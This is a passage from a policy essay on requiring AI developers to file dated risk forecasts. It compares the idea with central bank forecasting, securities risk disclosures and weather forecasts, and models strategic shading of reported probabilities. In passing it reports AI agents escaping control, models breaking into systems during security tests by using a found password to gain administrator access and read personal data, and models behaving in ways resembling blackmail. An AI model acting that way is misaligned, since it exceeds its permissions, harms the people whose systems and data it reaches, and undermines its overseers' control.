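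After an accident, almost any failure can look obvious, so the presumption should depend on records made beforehand. A failure might count as obvious if it was on the registry's common list, if two competitors had filed forecasts for it, or if it had already happened at the developer's own company. The last test would have covered an escape by OpenAI's agents, given the losses of control that California says the company acknowledged. A developer could avoid the presumption by listing every failure it can think of and giving each a probability of 0.01%, but after an accident it would have to defend that figure.

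This third design seems the best, because it penalises developers for staying silent about a risk and reduces their liability for writing it down. No country has tried it for AI, and the evidence that it would change what developers write comes from securities law and from experiments with fictional car companies.

### A licence to cause harm?

Lawyers for accident victims have good reason to distrust any safe harbour. A developer could file a 30% chance of a break-in, carry on with the test, and later say it had warned everyone, so filing would work like a permit. The people whose systems its agents entered never agreed to the risk, and the law would stop them from making full use of the best evidence against the developer. *Driven to Safety*, a report that takes the claimants' side, argues that half a century of lawsuits pushed manufacturers to make cars safer, and cites the exposure of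 internal documents in the Pinto litigation as an example. If courts had kept such documents from juries, car makers might have felt less pressure.

The best reply is that the law can protect the act of writing a forecast without protecting the decision to run the risk. Under the third design, the victim could still show the jury the 30% figure and recover the full loss. The developer would also face punitive damages if it had omitted a safeguard that was worth buying at a 30% risk. Even where the protection applied, claimants could seek punitive damages using alerts, test results and testimony, as they could without the registry. They couldn't use the forecast for that purpose, but an unprotected developer would probably never have written it, or would have written a much lower number.

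That last step is a guess about how developers behave, and it is wrong if they would have filed honestly anyway. It also does not support broader protection. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping the liability of developers that obtain a federal safety certificate, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. They acknowledge that the nuclear cap does not limit the harm itself. If a capped developer's agents caused a $1 billion loss and the cap was $200 million, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $800 million, and the developer would have less reason to pay for further safeguards.

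## What central banks' published forecasts show

Central banks have published forecasts for decades. Several times a year they issue dated predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment, which anyone can later compare with official statistics. Central banks, like AI developers, influence what they predict, because the interest rates they set affect all three.

### Why central banks publish forecasts

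A change in interest rates can take a year or two to have its full effect on prices, so a central bank has to act on the inflation it expects. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve until 2014, writes in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that publishing the forecast shows the public why the bank made a decision and helps people predict how it will react to events. If workers and companies trust the bank to bring inflation back to its target, they are also less likely to set off a spiral of rising pay and prices.

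Accountability is another reason to publish forecasts. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, are unelected. When they publish a forecast, they have to explain why their view has changed since the last one and what caused any large errors.

Central banks are judged mainly on whether they meet their targets, not on their forecasts. The British government sets a 2% inflation target, and the Bank of England's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. In the foreword to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), chief economist Huw Pill writes that the Monetary Policy Committee's job is "to meet the inflation target, and that is how it should be judged".

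A central bank influences the inflation it forecasts, but it can still be judged because it has a target as well as a forecast. If the Bank forecasts 4% inflation, raises interest rates further than the forecast assumed and hits its 2% target, its policy worked even though its forecast was wrong. AI developers have almost no equivalent of the target, since their safety frameworks rarely set a numerical limit on risk. A developer that filed a forecast with a 90% chance of a break-in and then suffered one would get an excellent score, but somebody would still have to decide whether it should have run the system at all.

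### Fan charts, rate paths and dots

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts in the 1990s. A fan chart shows past inflation as a line, which opens into shaded bands covering the next three years. The Bank draws the darkest band so that inflation should fall inside it 30% of the time. Around it are two pairs of lighter bands, and each pair, one band above and one below, should contain inflation another 30% of the time. Inflation should land outside the whole fan the remaining 10% of the time.

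Three numbers determine the bands for each date: a central value, an uncertainty and a skew. The central value is the mode, or most likely outcome. In the traditional method, the Bank joined halves of two bell curves at the mode, with a standard deviation of s₁ below it and s₂ above it. The average of past forecast errors determined the overall width. If the committee thought inflation was more likely to be above the mode than below it, it made s₂ larger than s₁. The chance of an outcome above the mode is then

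s₂ / (s₁ + s₂),

and the mean is about 0.8 × (s₂ − s₁) above the mode. With a mode of 2%, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1.5, there is a 60% chance that inflation will exceed 2%, and the mean forecast is 2.4%.

An AI developer could use the same format to forecast a quantity, such as the number of successful jailbreaks in a quarter, but would need only one probability to forecast a single event.

The Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path that market participants expect, even if the committee expects something else. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden instead publish a forecast of their own interest rate and base their economic forecast on it. Their staff told Bernanke that market participants treat these paths as forecasts rather than promises, and sometimes disagree with them. A developer's equivalent of the rate path would be a schedule of the safeguards it expects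 to have in place.

Up to 19 Fed policymakers each submit their own projections, which the Fed publishes without names. The chart of their interest-rate projections is called the dot plot. Publishing individual projections lets a divided committee release numbers without agreeing on one, as Anthropic's staff could have done for the risk from automated research. One flaw in the dots is that each policymaker assumes the interest rates they consider appropriate, which may not be the rates they expect the committee to set. A developer's staff would similarly have to agree whether to forecast with the safeguards they wanted or the ones they expected to get.

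### Forecasts released after five years

The Fed's staff also prepare a forecast for each policy meeting, which the Fed keeps confidential until it releases the meeting's transcript about five years later. According to Bernanke, this secrecy lets the staff predict what the government will do about taxes and spending without seeming to speak for the Fed, whereas the Bank of England feels bound to assume that the government will do what it has announced.

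This is a working example of a sealed forecast, written for internal decisions and released on a schedule. The Bank of England similarly publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after eight years. Bernanke notes that the papers it released with the 2015 transcripts included reports on forecast errors more detailed than anything it had published at the time.

Even delayed publication can make people less candid. In 1993 the Fed's policymakers learned that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Fed then agreed to release them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in the meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but they found better preparation among less experienced members and thought the overall effect was probably good.

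A five-year delay would be too long for AI. Developers replace their models within months, and in California an injured person generally has two years to sue. It would make more sense to open a sealed entry when its forecast period ends, or earlier if a serious accident happens.

### The errors of 2021 to 2023

A common measure of central bank forecast accuracy is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Bernanke used this measure, expressed in percentage points, to compare six central banks' year-ahead inflation forecasts.

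| Central bank | 2015 to 2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. A symmetric 90% band would have needed to be over 16 points wide to include that outcome, and the Bank's fan chart was much narrower.

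All six central banks in the table were badly surprised at the same time, so the table doesn't show that the Bank was careless. Bernanke concluded that there was little reason to single out the Bank for criticism. The six banks can be compared only because they forecast roughly the same quantity over the same period. If AI developers made forecasts for a common list of failures, they could be compared in the same way after an accident.

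The Bank's staff also reran their models with the energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Those prices explained about half of the peak error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, says in *Central reservations* (2026) that it would be odd to call the original forecast a failure because of information nobody had when it was made.

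That is a fair defence, but a forecaster that excuses its errors has to let others check the excuse. The Bank has published its code, and *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods. A developer that blamed a bad forecast on an unforeseeable change in how people used its model would need to be equally open.

The errors after the peak look worse for the Bank, because its forecasts of inflation and pay were repeatedly too low and it accepts that outside shocks do not fully explain this. Bernanke regards a long run of errors in the same direction as a particularly strong sign that forecasters have misunderstood something. The Bank's unemployment forecasts have also been too high since 2015. The Bank tests its forecasts for such bias, for accuracy, and for efficiency, meaning whether the forecasters made good use of what they knew. Over the past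 decade, none of the alternatives it tested, including simple statistical models and the average of outside forecasters, would have done better overall. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks.

### Testing the bands

Researchers test a fan chart by counting how often outcomes fall inside each band. The slides for *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) report that the Bank of England's inflation fans were relatively well calibrated and its growth fans less so. A statistical method that estimates the edges of the distribution directly did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

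Such tests have less data than they seem to. The Bank makes 40 quarterly forecasts in a decade, but forecasts that look a year ahead overlap, so one energy shock can make several in a row wrong. Only about ten cover entirely separate years. If a band had a 90% chance of containing each outcome, all ten would fall inside it 35% of the time. If the chance were only 80%, this would still happen 11% of the time, so ten out of ten would not clearly distinguish the two. AI developers' forecasts would have the same problem if one widely shared software flaw let several companies' agents escape in the same month.

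The Bank must also choose which past errors to use. For its current fans, it uses errors since 2004 but leaves out those made during the pandemic because it was exceptional. This may be sensible for an ordinary year, but it makes the bands narrower than the full record would. An AI developer that left out its "exceptional" incidents would get similarly reassuring forecasts, even though those incidents matter most.

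### What Bernanke recommended

The Bank of England's governing body commissioned the review in May 2023, after the surge in inflation, and announced in July that Ben Bernanke would lead it. He and his team held about 60 interviews, and he spent three weeks at the Bank watching staff prepare a forecast. His most serious finding was that some of the software was out of date and the main economic model had significant shortcomings. Staff were so busy producing the next forecast that they had little time to fix either. They usually started from the previous forecast and made small changes, so a deeper mistake could go unnoticed for years.

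Bernanke also recommended dropping the fan charts. The committee adjusted their width and skew with little or no quantitative analysis, he wrote, which gave "a false sense of precision". It also adjusted each chart separately, although higher inflation risks ought to affect the charts for growth and unemployment too. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts communicated little, and the media rarely showed them. He suggested instead publishing the record of past errors, a written description of the risks, and scenarios for events such as a sharp rise in energy prices.

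He also criticized the central forecast in the fan chart. In August 2022 the Bank predicted high inflation and a long recession, partly because it had to assume that the government would not help households with their energy bills. Hardly anyone expected the government to withhold help. The forecast was properly conditional, but it misled readers who missed the condition about what the Bank believed. A developer could mislead people in the same way by making its forecast conditional on safeguards that it privately doubted would work.

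MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that the Bank of England said it would accept all twelve recommendations. The Bank has still kept its fan charts. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced that the Bank would keep publishing the charts "for now", base their width on past errors, and describe the balance of risks in words. Each committee member would also explain their own view in the minutes.

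In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor says the only previous case in recent memory was in May 2020. By July the Bank had restored the central forecast, alongside a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario, and its fan charts were no longer skewed.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenarios can explain a risk better than a shaded band. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Central bank communications and uncertainty* that relying on one forecast risked making policymakers look more certain than they were. According to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee also think scenarios suit uncertain times.

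But it is much harder to hold anyone to a scenario. In the adverse scenario of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July, inflation peaked at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027, compared with about 3.2% at the end of 2026 in the central forecast. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November predicted about 5% by the middle of 2027, above even the adverse scenario. In July the Bank had said that outcomes worse than the adverse scenario were possible but less likely. It gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether it underestimated the risk.

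Taylor defends the fan chart for a related reason. The uncertainty remains whether or not the Bank draws it, or as he puts it, "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". He suggests that the Bank could give some guidance on how probable its scenarios are. It can do this at least in part, because staff set the energy prices in the most extreme April scenario at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options markets.

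The main users of an AI developer's risk forecasts would be auditors, researchers and courts, who need numbers they can check. Aikman and colleagues were able to test the Bank of England's probability bands because the bands were numerical. A developer could cite Bernanke's review, which objects that the public ignores such bands, as a reason to publish scenarios instead of probabilities, but that objection matters little when the public is not the main audience.

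His objection to false precision is more serious. The committee had decades of quarterly data and still couldn't justify its adjustments, and a developer estimating the risk of a novel weapon has far less data. The Bank therefore kept the part of the fan chart that was based on its forecasting record and described the rest in words. A developer could do the same for common kinds of misbehaviour, where it has past forecasts to learn from. It has no such record for catastrophes, so it would have to label the figure as judgement and file its reasoning alongside.

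### Officials who shade their forecasts

Fed policymakers have no profits to protect, but there is evidence that some of them adjust their forecasts to get the interest rates they want. Only 12 of the up to 19 policymakers vote at any one time, and most regional Fed bank presidents take turns voting. In *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, Tillmann (2011) compared the inflation forecasts of voters and non-voters on the FOMC, the Fed's rate-setting committee. Non-voters who wanted higher interest rates systematically forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who wanted lower rates forecast less. Tillmann attributes this to non-voters using their forecasts to influence the discussion.

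The pattern would be suspicious only if it were stronger in some people than in others. Somebody who honestly expects high inflation should also want higher interest rates. *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) found that members who voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation. Members may also differ because of their past experiences. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2017) found that the inflation policymakers had lived through helped predict their votes.

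Neither explanation easily accounts for a difference between voters and non-voters, because a regional president's life history doesn't change when they gain or lose a vote. Eichler and Lähner, in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, found another sign of strategy in forecasts from 1992 to 2004. Regional presidents' forecasts had a regional bias, which was stronger when they had no vote and in the year before they were up for election. Members of the Fed's central board, who always vote, also forecast differently from regional presidents, so voting is not the only difference between the groups. The evidence for shading is good but indirect, since no study can observe what a policymaker privately believed.

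Shading may also make forecasts less useful. Christina Romer and David Romer (2008) found that the policymakers' inflation forecasts contained no useful information beyond the staff's. In a companion paper, Tillmann (2011) suggested that concern for reputation could be responsible. Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent (2012) offered the kinder explanation that policymakers may have been describing a bad case they wanted to guard against. If so, it is unfair to score their figures as predictions. A registry can prevent this confusion by asking forecasters for the probability they believe and putting any worst case in a separate field.

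Researchers could detect the shading only because the Fed eventually released the forecasts with names attached. If a developer filed only a single agreed figure, nobody could tell whether safety staff with no say over a release had raised their estimates, or whether managers who wanted the release had lowered theirs. Researchers could run the same test if the individual estimates were kept under seal and later released with names.

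### When people rely too much on a public forecast

Even an honest public forecast can do harm if people give it too much weight, as Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everyone wants to estimate some fact about the economy correctly, but also wants to act as others do. Each person has a private estimate, and everyone sees the same public forecast. The public forecast also helps each person predict what others will do, because others will react to it too, so people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

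Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β that of each private estimate, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching others relative to being right. The weight people put on the public forecast is

α / (α + (1 − r)β).

If only accuracy matters (r = 0), people give a public forecast a quarter as precise as their private estimates a weight of 20%. If matching others is three times as important as being right (r = 0.75), they give it 50%. Everyone then shares much of the forecast's error, and the average squared error is 25% higher than if nobody had published a forecast.

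Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this result depends on unlikely numbers. In this model, publishing a forecast always helps if it is at least as precise as each private estimate. In the example with r = 0.75, publishing an equally precise forecast would cut the average squared error by 32%. Making an existing public forecast more precise can do harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as private information. Morris, Shin and Hui Tong answered that private estimates often share errors, which makes harm more plausible. Michael Woodford (2005) objected to how the model measures welfare. If acting alike has real benefits for society, as it may when companies set prices, a more precise public forecast always helps.

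Svensson seems to have the better argument about central banks, since the Bank of England's forecasts have been at least as accurate as the average of outside forecasters. The same argument should hold for most readers of an AI developer's forecast. A hospital, for example, knows far less than the developer about how the developer's agents behave, so relying on an honest forecast would usually improve the hospital's own estimate.

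Rival developers are a different case, because they have good private information about similar models and a reason not to stand out. If the first company to publish gave 0.1%, others might move their figures towards it, and the registry's forecasts would no longer be independent. The registry could prevent this by sealing all entries until every developer has filed.

### How far the comparison holds

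Statisticians independent of the Bank of England publish Britain's inflation rate every month. By contrast, a serious AI failure may not occur for years, and the developer is often the first, or only, organisation that could notice it, so someone else should also look for incidents. Forecasts have to specify which figure will count, because even official statistics are revised. The Bank's growth forecasts look better against the first published figures than against later revisions.

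Central banks also face almost no legal risk from being wrong. American law excludes policy judgements from negligence claims against the federal government, and a British family whose mortgage payments rose after a bad forecast has no realistic claim against the Bank of England. Its officials face an uncomfortable hearing in Parliament and bad headlines instead. Central banks' forecasts are therefore no evidence that companies would publish candid figures that claimants could use against them. American companies' profit forecasts, which became more common after Congress gave them legal protection, are better evidence on that question.

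Competition weakens the comparison further. The Bank of England is the only body that sets British interest rates, so it can't lose customers to a rival with a more optimistic forecast. An AI developer that published a 6% chance of a break-in could lose business to one that published no forecast.

A developer has much more direct control over many of the outcomes it forecasts than a central bank does. The Bank could do nothing about gas prices in 2022, and higher interest rates would have taken many months to bring inflation down. A developer can cut a test system's internet connection in minutes, so its forecasts of its own tests should change quickly when its precautions change. It also has fewer outside shocks to blame when something goes wrong.

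Fed staff prepare their forecast with little or no input from the policymakers who use it. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to Bernanke's review from economists who follow the Bank of England, and report a debate about whether the Bank's staff should own its forecast too. An AI developer could copy the Fed by having its safety evaluators file a forecast that executives cannot edit, and the executives who approve the release file their own. The evaluators would still depend on those executives for their budgets and promotions, so an outside forecast of the same event would be a useful check on both forecasts.

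## Why developers might hedge or shade their forecasts

A developer that agrees to file forecasts can still make them useless. It can hedge, either by choosing words so vague that no outcome contradicts them or by warning of so many failures that the list covers almost anything that goes wrong. It can also forecast strategically, reporting a probability that differs from what it believes because of how other people will react. It might report a lower probability to reassure customers, or a higher one to look responsible or to influence regulation. Some central bankers seem to shade their forecasts strategically, even though they have no product to sell.

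### Vague wording

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, a State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

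An AI developer's staff can agree on a phrase to describe a risk without agreeing on how large the risk is. Anthropic had no consensus on the likelihood of harm from automated research, but it still gave that risk a verbal rating.

Kent and a colleague made a table assigning odds to five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language "a bogus precision". Kent replied that phrases such as "may well" let a writer hint at odds that the evidence could not support. He never got the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary. His colleague David Wark surveyed intelligence staff and, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases.

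American intelligence agencies have an official scale for probability phrases, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the scale helps readers. In the study, 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. When readers saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. When the official range appeared in brackets beside the phrase, the overlap was 66%. Giving readers a link to the scale or a pop-up box helped much less.

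That measure was harsh because it penalized readers for giving a narrower range inside the official one. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) removed this penalty and found agreement of 51% for words alone, about 60% for the link and the pop-up, and 82% for the brackets. The formats ranked in almost the same order as before, so the results still support putting the numbers in the text.

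Official scales also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" starts at 66% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and at 60% for NATO. For American intelligence, it starts at 55%. None of these scales suits catastrophes. The lowest step on the American one, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so developers can't use it to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 0.005% risk. Anthropic called severe, undetected misalignment "very unlikely". On the American scale, that would be a chance of at least 5%, which is presumably not what the company meant.

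Vague wording can work against a developer. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that readers tend to overestimate low probabilities expressed in words, so a developer with good evidence that a risk is tiny would do better to give the number. A developer with weaker evidence, or a higher risk to report, has more reason to prefer words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes people's preference for verbal probabilities as "potentially strategic".

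### Warning of everything

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to describe the main risks to their business, and since 2005 most have also had to do so in their annual reports. Their lists of risks are very long because an extra paragraph has almost no downside for the company, while a missing one can lead to a lawsuit. The securities safe harbour gives companies a further reason to add warnings.

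Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that American annual reports had become longer and more repetitive, with more boilerplate, and that three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all the growth in length. Risk factor sections still contain some information. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors responded to what they wrote. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) counted details such as names, dates and amounts of money, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to risk factors that were more specific by this measure. A pre-registered forecast consists largely of such details.

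A blanket warning can also mislead people when the event it describes has already happened. Facebook told investors that others might misuse its users' data, although it had known since 2015 that a researcher had passed such data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, accused Facebook of presenting misuse it knew about as hypothetical. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case in 2019, without admitting or denying the accusation. In 2018 staff at Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private information. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeal court let investors sue over that statement in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

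In both cases the argument was about what "could" or "may" implies. A dated probability leaves less room for that argument. If a developer forecasts a 5% chance of a break-in that it knows has already happened, the forecast is false.

### The share offerings of 2026

AI companies' share offerings give mixed evidence. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) dismisses most of any such document as "repetitious boilerplate", though he thinks some parts deserve attention.

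But Anthropic did not present its known incidents as hypothetical. Mills reports that the company told investors about its models' break-ins during security tests. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail.

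Anthropic's broader warnings are much harder to use. It tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is true at any probability above zero. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, compares this with Dario Amodei's personal estimate of 10% to 25%. Readers disagree about which way Anthropic is shading the risk. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", whereas Mowshowitz thinks the company is downplaying the danger "quite a lot". If Anthropic gave a probability, they might still disagree about it, but they would know what the company was claiming.

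A long list of risks can still be incomplete. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had compiled with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned their loss of skills. Developers also have a reason to hedge if they think their statements could be used against them in court. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

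SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, comes closer to the Facebook pattern. In its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX warns that the less restricted modes of its Grok chatbot carry a risk of "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". The Reuters journalists Satter, Wang and Dastin report that Grok had already produced a surge of sexualised images, most visible in late 2025 and early 2026. However, SpaceX says in the same section that authorities in several countries are investigating allegations that people used its AI to make such images, so a careful reader would learn about the problem despite the word "potential".

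SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, made a stronger complaint about SpaceX's account of the xAI purchase. SpaceX warned that combining businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming". According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC told the SEC in a letter that the company had failed to mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left by late March. SOC was already a critic of SpaceX and owns none of its shares, and its letter is an accusation rather than a finding. If SOC is right, SpaceX gave investors a general warning in place of a specific fact they would have wanted.

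### Understating and overstating

Shaded numbers are harder to detect than vague words, because outsiders can't observe what a developer believes. Suppose a developer's safety staff think there is a 2% chance that someone will use a new model in a serious cyberattack within a year. The release is a week away, a large customer is nervous, and the nearest competitor has published no forecast, so the developer files 0.5%. If no attack follows, as is likely at either figure, outsiders can't tell from the outcome that the forecast was shaded.

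People more often accuse AI companies of overstating risks than of understating them. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction so that governments would burden their open-source competitors with regulation. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies called for a global slowdown in frontier development in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. A sceptic could see the warnings as advertising for a very powerful product, but a company may also sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, which is roughly how Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position.

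An earlier case shows why such arguments are hard to settle. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it, for example to generate fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI's defenders could answer that the delay had given people time to prepare, or that the risk had been real but small. OpenAI had not published an estimate of how likely misuse was within nine months of a full release, so neither side could check how large it had thought the risk was.

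### A model of what a developer would report

A small model helps to show when a developer would shade its forecast up and when it would shade it down. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A developer believes that the probability of a failure is *p* and reports *r*. It faces three costs:

- *c·r*, the trust it loses now by publishing a high figure.
- *K*(1 − *r*), the blame it suffers if the failure happens. The higher its forecast was, the less it looks taken by surprise. Since the failure happens with probability *p*, the expected cost is *pK*(1 − *r*).
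- *s*(*r* − *p*)², the expected penalty for a worse Brier score, where *s* is how much the developer cares about its score.

Adding the costs and setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives *c* − *pK* + 2*s*(*r* − *p*) = 0, so the cheapest report is

r = p + (pK − c) / (2s).

The developer overstates the risk if the expected blame, *pK*, is greater than the loss of trust, *c*, and understates it if *pK* is smaller. For example, with *p* = 1%, *c* = 1 and *s* = 50, if *K* = 200, the expected blame is 2 and the developer reports 2%, twice what it believes. If *K* = 50, the expected blame is 0.5 and it reports 0.5%. It reports the risk honestly only if *K* = 100, when the expected blame equals the loss of trust.

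The same formula also covers other motives. A company benefits from causing alarm if it hopes a high figure will lead to rules that hurt its competitors, so its *c* is negative. With *c* = −1 and *K* = 50, it reports 2.5%. If a high forecast would *increase* the damages after an accident, as company lawyers fear, *K* is negative. With *K* = −50 and *c* = 1, the formula gives a figure below zero, so the developer reports no risk at all.

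Raising the scoring stakes shrinks the bias because *s* is in the denominator. If *s* rises from 50 to 500, the reports of 2% and 0.5% become 1.1% and 0.95%. If *s* is zero, the developer has no scoring penalty to restrain it, and its best report is 0% when blame would do it little harm and 100% when blame would do it a lot. Warning of everything is close to reporting 100%, and vague wording makes this possible because nobody can compute a score.

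This penalty is weak when probabilities are small, as with any Brier score. If the true risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the penalty for reporting 0% falls a hundredfold because the formula squares the error, but the trust the developer keeps by doing so falls only tenfold. Suppose a regulator wants the developer's report to be within a tenth of its belief, with *c* = 1 and *K* = 50. Then *s* has to be about 250 at *p* = 1% and about 50,000 at *p* = 0.01%.

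The logarithmic score avoids most of this problem. For a small risk, the penalty for halving the reported figure is about 0.19 × *s* × *p*, so it shrinks in proportion to the risk, as does the trust preserved by halving it. With *K* = 50 and *s* = 50, a developer that believed the risk was 1% would report 0.99%, and one that believed it was 0.01% would report about 0.0098%. This is another reason to prefer the logarithmic score for rare failures, if the developer cares about its score at all.

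The model simplifies a good deal. Blame after an accident probably doesn't fall linearly as the forecast rises, and a developer may not know its own *K* until a jury sets it. The model also assumes that readers take the forecast at face value, although they may suspect the shading and correct for it.

### Forecasting for reputation

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) studied forecasters whose readers consider the forecasters' motives. In one of their two theories, a forecaster wants readers to believe it is well informed, and readers judge it by comparing its forecast with the outcome.

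Suppose everyone expects 20 successful jailbreaks of a model next quarter, but the developer's private tests point to 40. If the developer trusts both figures equally, its honest forecast is 30. Readers who expect honesty will work out from this that its tests pointed to 40. But the developer expects 30 jailbreaks, so it would look better informed if readers thought its tests had pointed to 30. To give that impression, it has to report 25. It shades its forecast towards what everyone already believed, even though it gains nothing from a low number as such.

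Sensible readers would notice this and stop taking exact figures at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that once readers correctly anticipate how forecasters report, the forecasts are imprecise rather than shaded. The developer can credibly convey only something rough, such as "more than usual". Concern for reputation can therefore make forecasts vague even when the developer has no wish to hide bad news.

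Their other theory deals with contests in which only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Here forecasters exaggerate their differences, because someone who is right along with everyone else has to share the credit. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) had made a similar argument about economists, whose employers gain publicity from a forecast that turns out to be the best. In twenty years of American growth forecasts, they found that the average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual's forecasts, yet many forecasters regularly departed widely from it. How far they departed depended on their industry, which fits the theory that those with the most to gain from publicity stray furthest.

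*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers reputation, contests and bias in one framework, and draws much of its evidence from financial analysts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and that bold forecasts did more damage to the inexperienced analysts' careers.

An established AI developer with a reputation for competence might similarly stay near its competitors' published figures, while a small company in need of attention might publish something startling. This is a guess, because AI companies have not filed enough comparable forecasts to test it. The theory does clearly imply, however, that prizes can distort forecasts. Suppose five developers all believe that a failure has a 10% chance of happening, and a registry rewards the one with the best score. If four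 of them report 10%, the fifth can report 0% and expect to win nine times out of ten. Even under a proper scoring rule, a developer that mainly wants to beat the others will take more risks with its forecast.

### Why some weather forecasters overstate rain

Weather forecasters are a good test of whether regular scoring keeps people honest, because they make hundreds of forecasts a year and see the results the next day. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the US National Weather Service gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. When The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave the same chance, it had historically rained only about 5% of the time. Some local television forecasters were much worse. In a study of Kansas City stations, it stayed dry about a third of the time when they had said rain was certain.

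The usual explanation is that viewers are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic and pleased when an expected shower never comes. In the model, this means *K* is large and *c* is small. A public agency predicts the same weather but has less need to please an audience, and its forecasts were well calibrated.

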